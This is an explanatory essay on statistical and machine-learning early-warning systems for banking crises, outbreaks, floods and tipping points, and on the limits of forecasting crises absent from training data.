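# Can learned early-warning systems anticipate crises absent from their training history?

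## What a learned early-warning system is and what counts as an unseen crisis

An early-warning system uses current measurements to estimate how likely a disaster is within a stated period. Experts can write the rule for making this estimate by hand, while a learned system derives it from past data using a statistical or machine-learning model. The builders collect many historical situations, a few of which ended in a crisis, and a fitting procedure finds the patterns that tended to come before the crises. Central banks use such models to watch for banking crises, and researchers have built others for civil wars and disease outbreaks.

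Crises are rare, and the next one may not look like any on record. Whether a system trained on past crises can warn of one absent from its training history depends partly on how people build and score such systems, and partly on what "absent" means. The word covers several situations, some much harder than others.

### A warning system for banks, step by step

In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) built a fairly conventional system for 15 advanced economies, using quarterly data from 1970 to 2016.

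Beutel and colleagues first chose ten indicators, the measured quantities that go into the model. These include credit relative to GDP, house prices, share prices, investment and the current account (roughly, what a country earns from abroad minus what it pays out). Most enter the model as gaps between the current value and its long-run trend. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), had identified the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes to interest and repayments, as one of the two best indicators. Beutel and colleagues left it out because the series starts too late. Using it would have excluded five of their 13 crises from before 2007.

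Then they needed labels, a list of which countries had a crisis and when. Most came from a database that European central banks compiled, and the final list had 22 crises. They kept only crises with at least partly domestic origins, because a model of each country's own indicators cannot detect trouble coming from abroad. That seems reasonable, but it means they scored the system only on crises it had some chance of catching.

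The third choice was the warning window, the period ahead in which the crisis must begin for an alarm to count as correct. Beutel and colleagues used a window of five to twelve quarters. Nobody can predict the exact quarter in which a banking crisis starts, and a warning a month ahead is not much use. Coudert and Idier (2017) point out that making banks hold more capital just before a crisis would worsen their situation, so supervisors need at least one to three years' warning. Each quarter in each country therefore gets a 1 if a crisis begins five to twelve quarters later, and a 0 if none begins within twelve. Beutel and colleagues excluded the four quarters just before each crisis and the crisis quarters themselves, which left 171 pre-crisis quarters and about 1,600 quiet ones.

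The model itself is a logit, a simple regression that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

Here the x's are the ten indicators, each in standard deviations from its average, and the b's are weights. Fitting means finding the weights that make the historical labels as likely as possible. The fitted constant b₀ was −2.77, so a country with every indicator at its average gets a probability of about 6%. The weights were 0.53 for the credit gap, 0.50 for investment, 0.43 for house prices and −0.63 for the current account. If each of those four moves one standard deviation from its average in the dangerous direction, the probability rises to about 33%. A more flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data), could replace the logit without changing any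 other step.

The last step is the alarm threshold, which was 10.9% on the full dataset. The country with the credit boom exceeds it and triggers an alarm, while the average country does not. The whole system consists of ten numbers, a weighted sum and a cutoff. If a crisis builds up in a way that leaves those ten numbers near their averages, the estimate stays at about 6%.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

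An early-warning system can miss a crisis or raise a false alarm when no crisis follows. On the full dataset, the bank model flagged 119 of the 171 pre-crisis quarters and missed the other 52. It also flagged 297 quiet quarters. These were fewer than one in five of all quiet quarters, but they meant that only 29% of the model's alarms were correct.

The reason is the base rate, which is how often crises occur regardless of what any indicator shows. The rarer crises are, the worse the problem becomes. In 1,000 country-years with 10 crises, a system that catches 80% of the crises and wrongly flags 10% of the quiet years would produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

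| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 |

The system catches 80% of crises, but only 8 of its 107 alarms, about 7.5%, are right. It would have to flag fewer than 1% of quiet years for half its alarms to be right at the same catch rate. The alarms are still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of a crisis from 1% to 7.5% and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%.

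Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this system is right in 899 cases out of 1,000, while a system that never raises an alarm is right in 990. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists this use of accuracy among the errors that reviewers keep finding in published prediction research.

Two other measures avoid the choice of a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random pre-crisis case above a random quiet one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of crises caught against the share of quiet periods wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. BIS's *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014) traces the tool to radar operators in the Second World War. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing models but easy to read too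 much into. The system in the table has an AUC of 0.85 when scored only on whether it raises an alarm, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 or 0, and lower is better. It also depends on the base rate, so a Brier score for a rare event means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate. The bank model scored 0.073 on the full dataset, while always forecasting the average frequency of 9.6% would have scored about 0.087. With a 1% base rate, the same strategy scores 0.0099, which looks almost perfect even though the forecast ignores every indicator.

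### Where to set the alarm

Suppose a miss causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F. If the probability of a crisis is p, the expected loss is p × M without an alarm and (1 − p) × F with one. Raising the alarm therefore gives the lower expected loss when p is above F / (F + M). For example, if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, express the same rule with a weight of μ on misses and 1 − μ on false alarms, which makes the threshold 1 − μ.

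In the example of 1,000 country-years, acting on the alarms prevents 8 misses but causes 99 false alarms, so it is better than ignoring them only if a miss does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does more than about 446 times as much harm, leaving the alarm on permanently is better still, because the years without an alarm contain 2 crises. Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, build this comparison into a score they call usefulness, which measures how much loss a model avoids relative to the better of always signalling and never signalling. They put a weight of 0.8 on misses, reasoning that an alarm only starts an internal investigation and that the serious harm from a false alarm comes from announcing it publicly.

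Weighting error rates equally can still weight individual errors unequally. Beutel and colleagues gave the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, but quiet quarters outnumber pre-crisis quarters by about nine to one, so a single miss counts as much as nine false alarms. Their threshold is therefore near 11% rather than 50%.

Many builders skip the cost rule and choose whichever threshold would have done best on past data. Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue that this fits the threshold to noise. In their simulations, the tuned threshold changed as new data arrived, and on fresh data it did worse on average than a threshold fixed in advance. The evidence is limited, since the fixed threshold did better in only slightly more than half of the runs and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Still, a threshold derived from stated costs cannot overfit past data, because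 it is not chosen by its performance on that data.

### How tests on past data can flatter

An in-sample test judges a model on the data used to fit it. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show why such tests shouldn't be trusted. They generated crises at random, with indicators that had no connection to them, and fitted a probit, a close relative of the logit. The probit fitted chance patterns in the data, so its in-sample AUC was significantly above 0.5 in all three simulated datasets, including one with 10,000 observations.

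An out-of-sample test uses data kept out of fitting, and its result depends heavily on how the researcher chooses those data. Standard cross-validation splits the observations into random groups and tests the model on each group in turn. With quarterly country data, this puts one quarter of a credit boom in the training set and the next quarter of the same boom in the test set. Beutel and colleagues think cross-validated scores are often closer to in-sample performance than to real forecasting performance.

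A recursive backtest is stricter because each forecast uses only what was available at its date. Holopainen and Sarlin ran one quarter by quarter from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016. A forecaster in early 2006 could generally train only on quarters up to early 2003, because nobody knew yet whether later quarters were pre-crisis. Statistics also come out late, so Holopainen and Sarlin delayed accounting data by two quarters and market data by one. They could not undo later revisions to the figures, so their test was slightly easier than forecasting in real time. *Failing Banks* (2025) uses the same method for waves of bank failures, forecasting each year's failure rate from data up to the year before, after an initial ten years of training data.

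In its backtest, the bank model caught 45 of 60 pre-crisis quarters and raised 35 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were right, compared with 29% on the full dataset. Most of that improvement came from the higher share of pre-crisis quarters in the test period, not from better skill. They made up a fifth of the quarters, about twice the usual share, which makes any given alarm more likely to be right.

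Leakage occurs when information about the test outcomes reaches the model during training or design. Kapoor and Narayanan sort it into eight types. One is temporal leakage, in which the training data include dates later than the test data. Another is the use of an indicator that stands in for the outcome, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Testing a model in one place and making claims about another also counts as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024, the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

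The bank model has safeguards against the obvious kinds of hindsight. Each trend uses only data up to its date (except in the first few years of each series, where the method needs an initial stretch of data), and the researchers fixed their sets of indicators on economic grounds before comparing models. A milder form of hindsight is nearly impossible to remove, because economists who choose indicators in 2018 have lived through the crisis they are testing on and know that house prices and credit mattered.

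### Four kinds of new crisis

The easiest crisis to anticipate is another instance of a familiar kind. Spain's banking crisis of the late 1970s and its next one, three decades later, both came with a boom and bust in house prices.

A crisis can also be familiar in kind but new to a place. Scientists had known of Ebola since 1976 from outbreaks in and around central Africa, but it caused its first large epidemic in West Africa in 2014. In such cases, the training data include the process behind the crisis, but local conditions may change how it unfolds.

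A crisis of a new size is larger than any in the record but works in a known way. Hurricane Irma in September 2017 was the first Category 5 storm on record to strike the Leeward Islands, and together with Hurricane Maria it damaged about 95% of the buildings on Saint Martin, according to *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*. A model may have the right variables but no examples at the values such a crisis reaches.

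The hardest case is a new mechanism, where the process behind the crisis is not in the data. The Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985, formed because chlorine from industrial chemicals reacted on the surfaces of polar clouds. There was no earlier episode to fit a model to.

Crises do not always fit into one category. The 2008 financial crisis was a familiar kind of credit and housing bust that spread partly through new kinds of mortgage securities. A new mechanism can also move old indicators in the usual direction, so a model might warn correctly even if it includes nothing about that mechanism. For a warning system, whether historians would call a crisis unprecedented probably matters less than whether the indicators behave as they did before earlier crises.

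"Out of sample" means only that the researcher kept some cases out of training. Those cases may closely resemble the ones used for training, so an out-of-sample crisis is not necessarily unprecedented. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, separates interpolation, where an input is similar to the training data, from extrapolation, where it lies outside that data. Neural networks generally do very well at interpolation.

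*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) measures the difference on eight datasets. After a standard compression of the inputs, between 46.0% and 99.6% of randomly chosen test points fell inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every training point. This share is a rough guide because it depends on the coordinates. On one dataset it dropped to 1.3% when the researchers used all 14 variables. They then forced extrapolation by withholding roughly the top 10% of one variable at a time and retraining. Every method that relied on a single trained model scored worse on all eight datasets than it had on ordinary splits.

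By this standard, the bank backtest is a real out-of-sample test, but it tests novelty only modestly. Its 60 pre-crisis quarters come from a handful of national crises, most of which were part of the same international crisis, and credit and house price booms had already preceded banking crises in several of the sample's countries.

### Predicting a crisis and detecting one early

"Early warning" also covers both prediction and early detection. Prediction estimates the probability of a crisis before it starts, while early detection identifies a crisis that is already under way but that most people have not yet felt.

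Earthquakes show the difference. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs a warning system on the West Coast called ShakeAlert, and the USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* states that it "is not earthquake prediction". A rupturing fault sends out fast waves, at about 3.7 miles per second, that rarely do much damage, and slower, more destructive ones at about 2.5. Sensors near the fault pick up the fast waves, computers estimate the earthquake's location and size within seconds, and the alert travels by telecommunications, far faster than either wave. The damaging waves take about 20 seconds to reach a town 50 miles away, which leaves time to slow a train or get under a table.

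Detection depends less on history than prediction does. ShakeAlert only has to recognize the first seconds of an earthquake, so it needs no information about what happens in the months before one. Similarly, the COVID-19 alerts at the end of 2019 picked up reports of people who were already ill. A detection system therefore has a better chance with a new kind of crisis, provided that the crisis produces some signal the sensors can register. However, detection gives less warning than prediction, and how much that matters depends on the response. A few days' notice of an outbreak can be valuable, but detecting a bank run on the day it starts is too late for a supervisor who needs a year or more to build up capital.

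## What can be inferred about an event that is not in the data

A system can predict a crisis a year or more ahead only if something about the past still holds when the crisis comes. Statisticians can state fairly precisely what must stay the same, and how little anyone can conclude from the data if it doesn't.

### Changed inputs and changed rules

The training data for a warning system follow some distribution, a pattern of how often each combination of indicators x and outcome y occurs. It splits into two parts:

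p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Distribution shift is a change in how often the indicators take given values, or in how likely a crisis is when they do.

If only p(x) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, credit booms may become more common, but a boom of a given size is as dangerous as before. If p(y | x) changes, a boom of the same size carries a different risk, perhaps because the government has started insuring deposits and savers no longer rush to withdraw them.

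Covariate shift is the more tractable problem, because builders can reweight the old data. If booms made up 5% of past quarters and make up 20% of present ones, each past boom gets a weight of 4 in the fitting. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for this method, in which the extra error depends on how far apart the old and new inputs are, how much data there is and how complex the model is. But as Buriticá and Engelke (2024) point out in *Progression*, reweighting requires training data that cover every input the model will receive. It can't help with a boom larger than any on record, because there are no past examples to reweight, even if the relation between booms and crises hasn't changed.

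### A bound on error under new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allowed both parts to change. They call the conditions behind the training data the source, S, and the conditions of use the target, T. For a model h that either raises an alarm or does not, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T is the share of cases the model gets wrong under the new conditions, and ε_S is the share it gets wrong under the old ones.

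The divergence, d, compares how often alarm rules disagree on old cases and on new ones. The rules are those that the fitting procedure could have chosen, such as different weightings of the same ten indicators. Any two rules disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones, and ½d is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. If two rules agree on almost every past case but disagree on 30% of the new ones, the past cases give little reason to prefer either, and one of them must be wrong about each new case on which they differ. Estimating d requires indicators but not outcomes. A central bank could train a classifier to tell recent quarters from old ones, and the better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. This works only for conditions that have already arrived, because it needs their indicators.

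The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on the old and new cases together. If it is large, no rule works well for both, and training on the old cases can't be expected to produce a good rule for the new ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail even when the divergence between the old and new inputs is zero. Measuring λ requires outcomes from the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues had in mind problems such as moving a spam filter from one user to another, where people mostly agree on what spam is. For an unprecedented crisis, the existence of a common rule is in dispute.

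The bound is more useful for identifying what has to go right than for calculating error rates. Its full version adds a term to account for estimating the divergence from a limited sample. For a weighted sum of ten indicators and as many new quarters as the bank dataset contains (roughly 1,770), that term alone is about 1.3 at 95% confidence, although no error rate can exceed 1. Like accuracy, the bound also treats all mistakes alike, so when crises are rare, a system could miss every one and still satisfy a very tight bound.

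### Fifty quiet years

Suppose a country has gone 50 years without a banking crisis. If the risk is a constant p per year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no crisis in 50 years is (1 − p)^50. That chance is 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual risk is about 5.8%.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less work. After n trials with no event, the upper bound is about 3/n, here 6%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

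An upper bound of 6% a year isn't very reassuring, since it allows up to a 46% chance of at least one crisis in the next decade. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without a crisis, and the assumption of constant risk would become implausible long before then.

The value of p that best fits zero events is zero, which nobody should use as an estimate, and the upper bound is not an estimate either. A Bayesian forecaster combines the data with a prior, a distribution for the risk held before seeing them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the result then depends on the prior. In its example, none of the 167 patients given a new contrast agent for medical imaging has had a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound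 of 1.8%, while using a prior centred on the old agent's record gives a 95th percentile of 0.11% and an expected risk of 0.022%.

Even priors meant to be neutral give different estimates. For the 50 years without a crisis, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, two of the usual choices, give expected risks of about 1.9% and 1.0%. The difference would be trivial if many crises had been observed.

### Why quiet years cannot reveal the detection rate

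Quiet periods show how often a system raises false alarms. If it flags 20 out of 1,000 quiet years, the false-alarm rate is about 2%. The detection rate is the share of crises that the system catches, and it can't be calculated when there are no crises on record. Any value from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well, and more quiet years don't narrow the range.

Without the detection rate, it is hard to know what an alarm means. With a base rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the probability of a crisis after an alarm is

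pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A record without crises is consistent with a system that would catch all of them, few of them or none, so it can't establish how much an alarm changes the probability of a crisis. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a base rate of 6%, the highest that 50 years without a crisis allow, an alarm raises the probability to 76% if the system catches every crisis. The probability stays at 6% if the system catches 2% of crises, and falls to zero if it catches none.

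The first crisis provides little evidence about a system's detection rate. If the system detected the only crisis so far, the 95% lower confidence bound on that rate is 5%. If it detected ten out of ten, the bound is 74%.

The newborn daughter of Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental blood-screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Those negatives were evidence only about the false-positive rate, so calculating the chance that she had the disorder also required estimates of how common it was (1 in 250,000) and how often the test caught it (99.9%). The chance was about 2% with the rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate and 5.3% with a prior based partly on expert advice, so the supposedly cautious bound made the positive result look less serious.

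### Flagging anything unfamiliar

A system with no past cases of a crisis to learn from can instead model normal conditions and flag departures from them, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems about this method and identifies practical conditions under which it can work.

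Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detecting abnormal cases can be impossible even when they never overlap with normal ones, because any finite set of normal observations is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two. Detection becomes possible if every abnormal case lies more than a known distance from every normal one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a past normal observation and flag the rest. It misses no abnormal cases, and its false alarms become rarer as normal data accumulate.

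This is a positive result, but the distance condition fails when a crisis builds up behind ordinary-looking indicators. Many unfamiliar situations are also harmless, so someone still has to work out whether a flagged situation is dangerous, which takes knowledge that the normal data do not contain.

### Extrapolating to a larger event

For an event of a new size, extreme value theory offers a principled way past the edge of the data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, start from this formula for the chance that a quantity X passes a level x, given that it has passed a high threshold u:

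P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ describes how far past the threshold observations usually go, and the shape γ describes how heavy the tail is. Under weak conditions, the formula holds whatever the distribution looks like below the threshold, much as the central limit theorem says that averages of many kinds of data approximately follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a river's annual peak has passed 5 metres in 10 of the last 100 years but has never reached 8 metres, and fitting the formula to those ten floods gives σ = 0.5 metres and γ = 0.2. A flood that passes 5 metres then has a chance of (1 + 0.2 × 3/0.5)^(−5), or about 1.9%, of passing 8. Since one year in ten has such a flood, the annual chance is about 0.19%, or once in 515 years.

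That answer depends heavily on γ, even with σ fixed:

| γ | Annual chance of passing 8 metres | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 (the maximum is 7.5 metres) | never |
| 0 | 0.025% | about 4,000 years |
| 0.2 | 0.19% | about 515 years |
| 0.4 | 0.47% | about 213 years |

With only ten floods above the threshold, the standard error of γ is roughly 0.4, so the data are barely enough to distinguish between these rows. A lower threshold would include more floods, but the approximation gets worse towards the middle of the distribution.

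Buriticá and Engelke also work out how far such extrapolation can go. The basic conditions cover events up to a fixed multiple rarer than passing the threshold, and the 8-metre flood is about 50 times rarer. Going further generally requires an assumption about how quickly the tail approaches its limiting shape.

These inferences require the larger event to come from the same process as the smaller ones. Engelke and colleagues explicitly assume that the training and test distributions are identical. If a dam upstream bursts, the ten earlier floods don't indicate how high the water will rise. The same condition applies when researchers use extreme value theory to estimate how often an AI model will misbehave over many more queries than they can test.

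Many crises also involve several extremes at once, such as heavy losses at many banks. No single family of curves covers all the ways extremes can coincide, so the estimate has to rely on the few occasions when at least one bank had very large losses.

### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, state the general rule that inference outside the range of the training inputs is impossible without extra assumptions. The builder of an early-warning system can assume that a fixed formula holds everywhere, that some property such as smoothness still holds outside that range, or that a known mechanism keeps operating.

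A model's predictions outside the range of its training data depend on assumptions built into the model, whether or not its builders notice them. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) trained several models on a cubic curve between −2 and 2 and looked at their predictions farther out. The linear model continued in a straight line, the random forest predicted a constant, and the neural network behaved arbitrarily, although it had fitted the training data almost perfectly. A warning system built on a random forest would therefore treat a credit boom twice the size of the largest on record much like the largest one.

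Pfister and Bühlmann propose an assumption that yields a range instead of a single guess. In its simplest version, the curve is never steeper outside the data than it was inside. Say the risk of a crisis is 12% at the largest credit gap on record, 10 points, and that within the record each extra point raised the risk by between 0 and 2 percentage points. At a gap of 15 points, the risk is then between 12% and 22%. The range sensibly widens with distance, but if bank runs start abruptly at 13 points, the assumption is false and the true risk may be far outside it. (Some researchers look for warnings of such thresholds in critical slowing down, a slower recovery from small disturbances.)

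Shen and Meinshausen found that a model can recover some of a curve beyond the range of its data if noise acts on the input. Statisticians usually add the noise after the curve, as in y = g(x) + noise, so the data reveal the curve only within the observed range of x. If instead y = g(x + noise), a country with a measured credit gap of 10 points may behave as though its gap were 12, and its losses then carry information about g(12). The method requires a model of the full spread of outcomes and a g that always rises or always falls, and more noise helps. Buriticá and Engelke instead extrapolate by rescaling both variables so that their relation becomes nearly linear in the tail. They show that this near-linear relation holds for a broad class of models, but not for all.

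Knowing a mechanism can let researchers extrapolate much further. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. A drug trial in adults is less informative about infants, because nobody fully understands how the drug's effects depend on age. Climate scientists have the same problem with greenhouse-gas levels that have never occurred. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, consider it infeasible to learn the climate's response to such levels from observations alone. They want AI climate models to include causes such as greenhouse gases explicitly, so that researchers can vary each one independently.

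### When people respond to the model

Banks and governments respond to economic forecasts, unlike rivers, which are unaffected by flood forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated from past data reflect how people behaved under past policies, so economists cannot rely on them to predict the effects of a new policy. His best-known example was the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a government tried to exploit this tendency by keeping inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs would disappear.

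The Lucas critique also applies to warning systems. If supervisors demand more capital whenever bank credit runs above trend, lending may move to firms that the statistics don't cover. The credit gap would then stay small while risk grows at those firms. The indicators can look normal throughout, because the change is in p(y | x), the probability of a crisis given the indicators.

A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly puts the risk at 40%, and the government responds to every alarm with measures that halve it. Crises now follow only 20% of alarms, so the model looks too pessimistic. If the builders refit it on these data without recording the government's response, it will estimate 20% for the same conditions. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the alarms and the measures will then stop, and the risk will return to 40%. A public forecast that a bank will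 fail can instead make the failure more likely, because it gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money.

A public forecast can still be accurate even if publishing it changes the risk. Suppose the actual risk is 0.4 × (1 − p) when the published probability is p. Publishing 40% lowers the risk to 24%, so the forecast is wrong, but publishing about 29% leads to a risk of about 29%. At least one forecast that matches the resulting risk exists whenever the risk changes continuously with the forecast. Finding it is hard because it requires knowing how people will respond to warnings that nobody has yet published.

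### Are unprecedented events unforecastable in principle?

Any record of the past is compatible with any future, so the record of crises alone cannot determine the probability of an event that has never happened. A forecaster also has to make assumptions, but evidence from outside that record can support some assumptions much better than others.

An event that has never happened can have causes that have happened before, so its probability can sometimes be estimated from theirs. Suppose a power plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. Even if they have never failed together, engineers can estimate the chance of both failing at 1 in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But if a flood disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the true risk is about 11 times that estimate, and engineers who haven't thought of floods will not include them in the estimate. In 2011,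 a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant at once.

The dispute is over the size of λ, the term in the domain-adaptation bound that is small when one rule fits both the old crises and the new one. Forecasters who rely on shared causes assume that such a rule exists, and sceptics doubt it. No statistical test can settle this in advance, because λ depends on outcomes that haven't occurred yet, but evidence about the mechanisms behind crises can still make one view more likely.

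How new an event is also depends on where the model's data come from. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note that record heat in one place may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global weather model's training data. Researchers can probe this possibility by withholding cyclones from training.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn against testing forecasts only on the extremes that occurred, which can seem to prove the sceptic right. If the best possible forecast has an average of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, the forecast average is at least two degrees too low on every day that passes 43°C, even though no forecast could have been better. A fairer test looks at all days, whether or not they passed 43°C, and checks the probability the forecasts gave to passing it.

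The ozone hole, which had no earlier episode to learn from, provides some evidence for each side. In 1974, eleven years before its discovery became public, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued from known chemistry that chlorine from industrial gases would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They were right about the cause but did not foresee the reactions on polar clouds, so the location and speed of the loss still came as a surprise.

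## Models trained on simulated tipping points

When there are no past examples of a crisis, developers can train a model on simulated ones. This helps only if the simulations resemble the real crisis. They may do so even when nobody knows the real system's equations, because very different systems behave in nearly the same way just before certain kinds of abrupt change. A model that learned this shared behaviour from made-up equations might detect it in a real system that has never collapsed.

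A tipping point is an abrupt change in a system that follows a gradual change in its conditions. For example, a lake may absorb fertilizer for decades and stay clear, then turn murky within a few years once the load passes a threshold. Mathematicians call this threshold a bifurcation, the point at which a stable state disappears or becomes unstable. When conditions change slowly, only a few types of bifurcation are common, and each has a normal form, the simplest equation that shows the same behaviour.

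### Critical slowing down

The normal form of the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state vanishes, is

dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system and r is the slowly changing condition. When r is positive, x stops changing at two values, √r and −√r. The upper one is stable, because x falls when it is above √r and rises when it is just below. If x drops below −√r, it keeps falling, which represents collapse. As r decreases, the two values move closer together until they meet at r = 0. When r is negative, there is no value at which x stops changing.

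Suppose a small shock moves x a distance y away from √r. Substituting x = √r + y gives

dy/dt = r − (√r + y)² = −2√r y − y²

For small y the last term is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks at a rate of α = 2√r. This rate falls to zero as r does, so the system recovers more and more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down.

Real systems receive small shocks all the time. If the shocks are random with strength σ, the variance of y settles at about σ²/(2α), because slow recovery lets the shocks pile up. The correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart is e^(−αΔ). Both rise as α falls. With σ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.5:

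| | r = 1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate α | 2 | 0.2 |
| Time for a disturbance to halve | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Variance of the fluctuations | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Correlation between successive measurements | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Distance from the stable state to the point of no return | 2 | 0.2 |

Someone who can measure only x, and doesn't know r or the equation, could still notice the change. The usual method is to compute the variance and the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements) in a moving window and check whether they trend upwards.

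In principle, the trend can be used to estimate when the tipping point will occur. Since α² = 4r, a steady fall in r makes α² fall in a straight line. If α² drops from 4 to 3 over ten years, the line reaches zero 30 years later. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate can be wrong if the drift speeds up or reverses, a different part of the system becomes the unstable one, or the system is still too far from the threshold for the normal form to apply. Slowing down also depends on conditions that are hard to check, including slow drift, small and simple noise, and enough good data.

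### A network trained on random equations

Variance and autocorrelation reflect only the linear term, −2√r y. Close to the threshold, the fluctuations grow large enough for the y² term to matter, and such higher-order terms differ between types of bifurcation. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a neural network could also learn the subtler patterns these terms produce.

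Bury and colleagues built the training set from randomly generated systems of two variables. Each variable's rate of change was a polynomial with randomly drawn coefficients, half of them set to zero. Software searched each system for fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations. (At a Hopf bifurcation a steady state gives way to oscillation, and at a transcritical one two states exchange stability.) The team then simulated each system with noise, once with the conditions drifting towards the bifurcation and once with them fixed. They cut every series off before the transition, so the network trained only on the approach. This produced 500,000 short series and 200,000 longer ones, which the network learned to sort into four classes, one for each type of bifurcation and one for no transition.

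Bury and colleagues tested the network on three mathematical models from ecology and epidemiology and on three sets of real data. The real data came from sediments recording eight episodes when the eastern Mediterranean lost its oxygen, laboratory experiments in which a heated tube of air starts to resonate loudly, and records of seven abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The network clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. It roughly tied with autocorrelation on the ancient climate data, and all three methods were little better than guessing on the number of infected people in a disease model. The network also usually identified the type of bifurcation.

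This is good evidence that a warning pattern can carry over from simulated systems to real ones. But Bury and colleagues chose the real datasets because earlier studies had already reported slowing down in them, so we can't tell from the results how often real collapses show the pattern. The cases with no transition were also easier to classify than they would be in practice. For the climate data, the researchers compared the seven real transitions with 70 artificial series generated by a simple random process. Real quiet periods contain odd trends and faulty measurements, so the false-alarm rate could well be higher in use.

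Other groups have trained networks in similar ways. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) reports success on real climate shifts and population collapses. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) trains networks on a physics model of magnets. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) tries to predict when a transition will come as well as whether it will.

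### Running a system past its breaking point

Bury's network needs simulated examples of systems approaching a tipping point, but a reservoir computer can sometimes predict a system's collapse after training only on its healthy behaviour. A reservoir computer is a network of several hundred or more artificial neurons with fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the weights that turn the neurons' activity into a prediction of the next measurement. When each prediction is fed back in as the next input, the network simulates the system on its own.

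Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, gave reservoir computers an extra input for the condition that drifts. One of their test systems was a simulated food chain in which the predators die out once the carrying capacity K, the amount of the bottom species that the environment can support, exceeds 0.99976. They trained the reservoir computers on data at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, where all the species survive, and then raised the K input. The food chains that the reservoir computers simulated also collapsed, at an average K of 0.9997. Just past the threshold, their predators survived for about 1,350 time units on average, compared with 1,330 in the original simulation.

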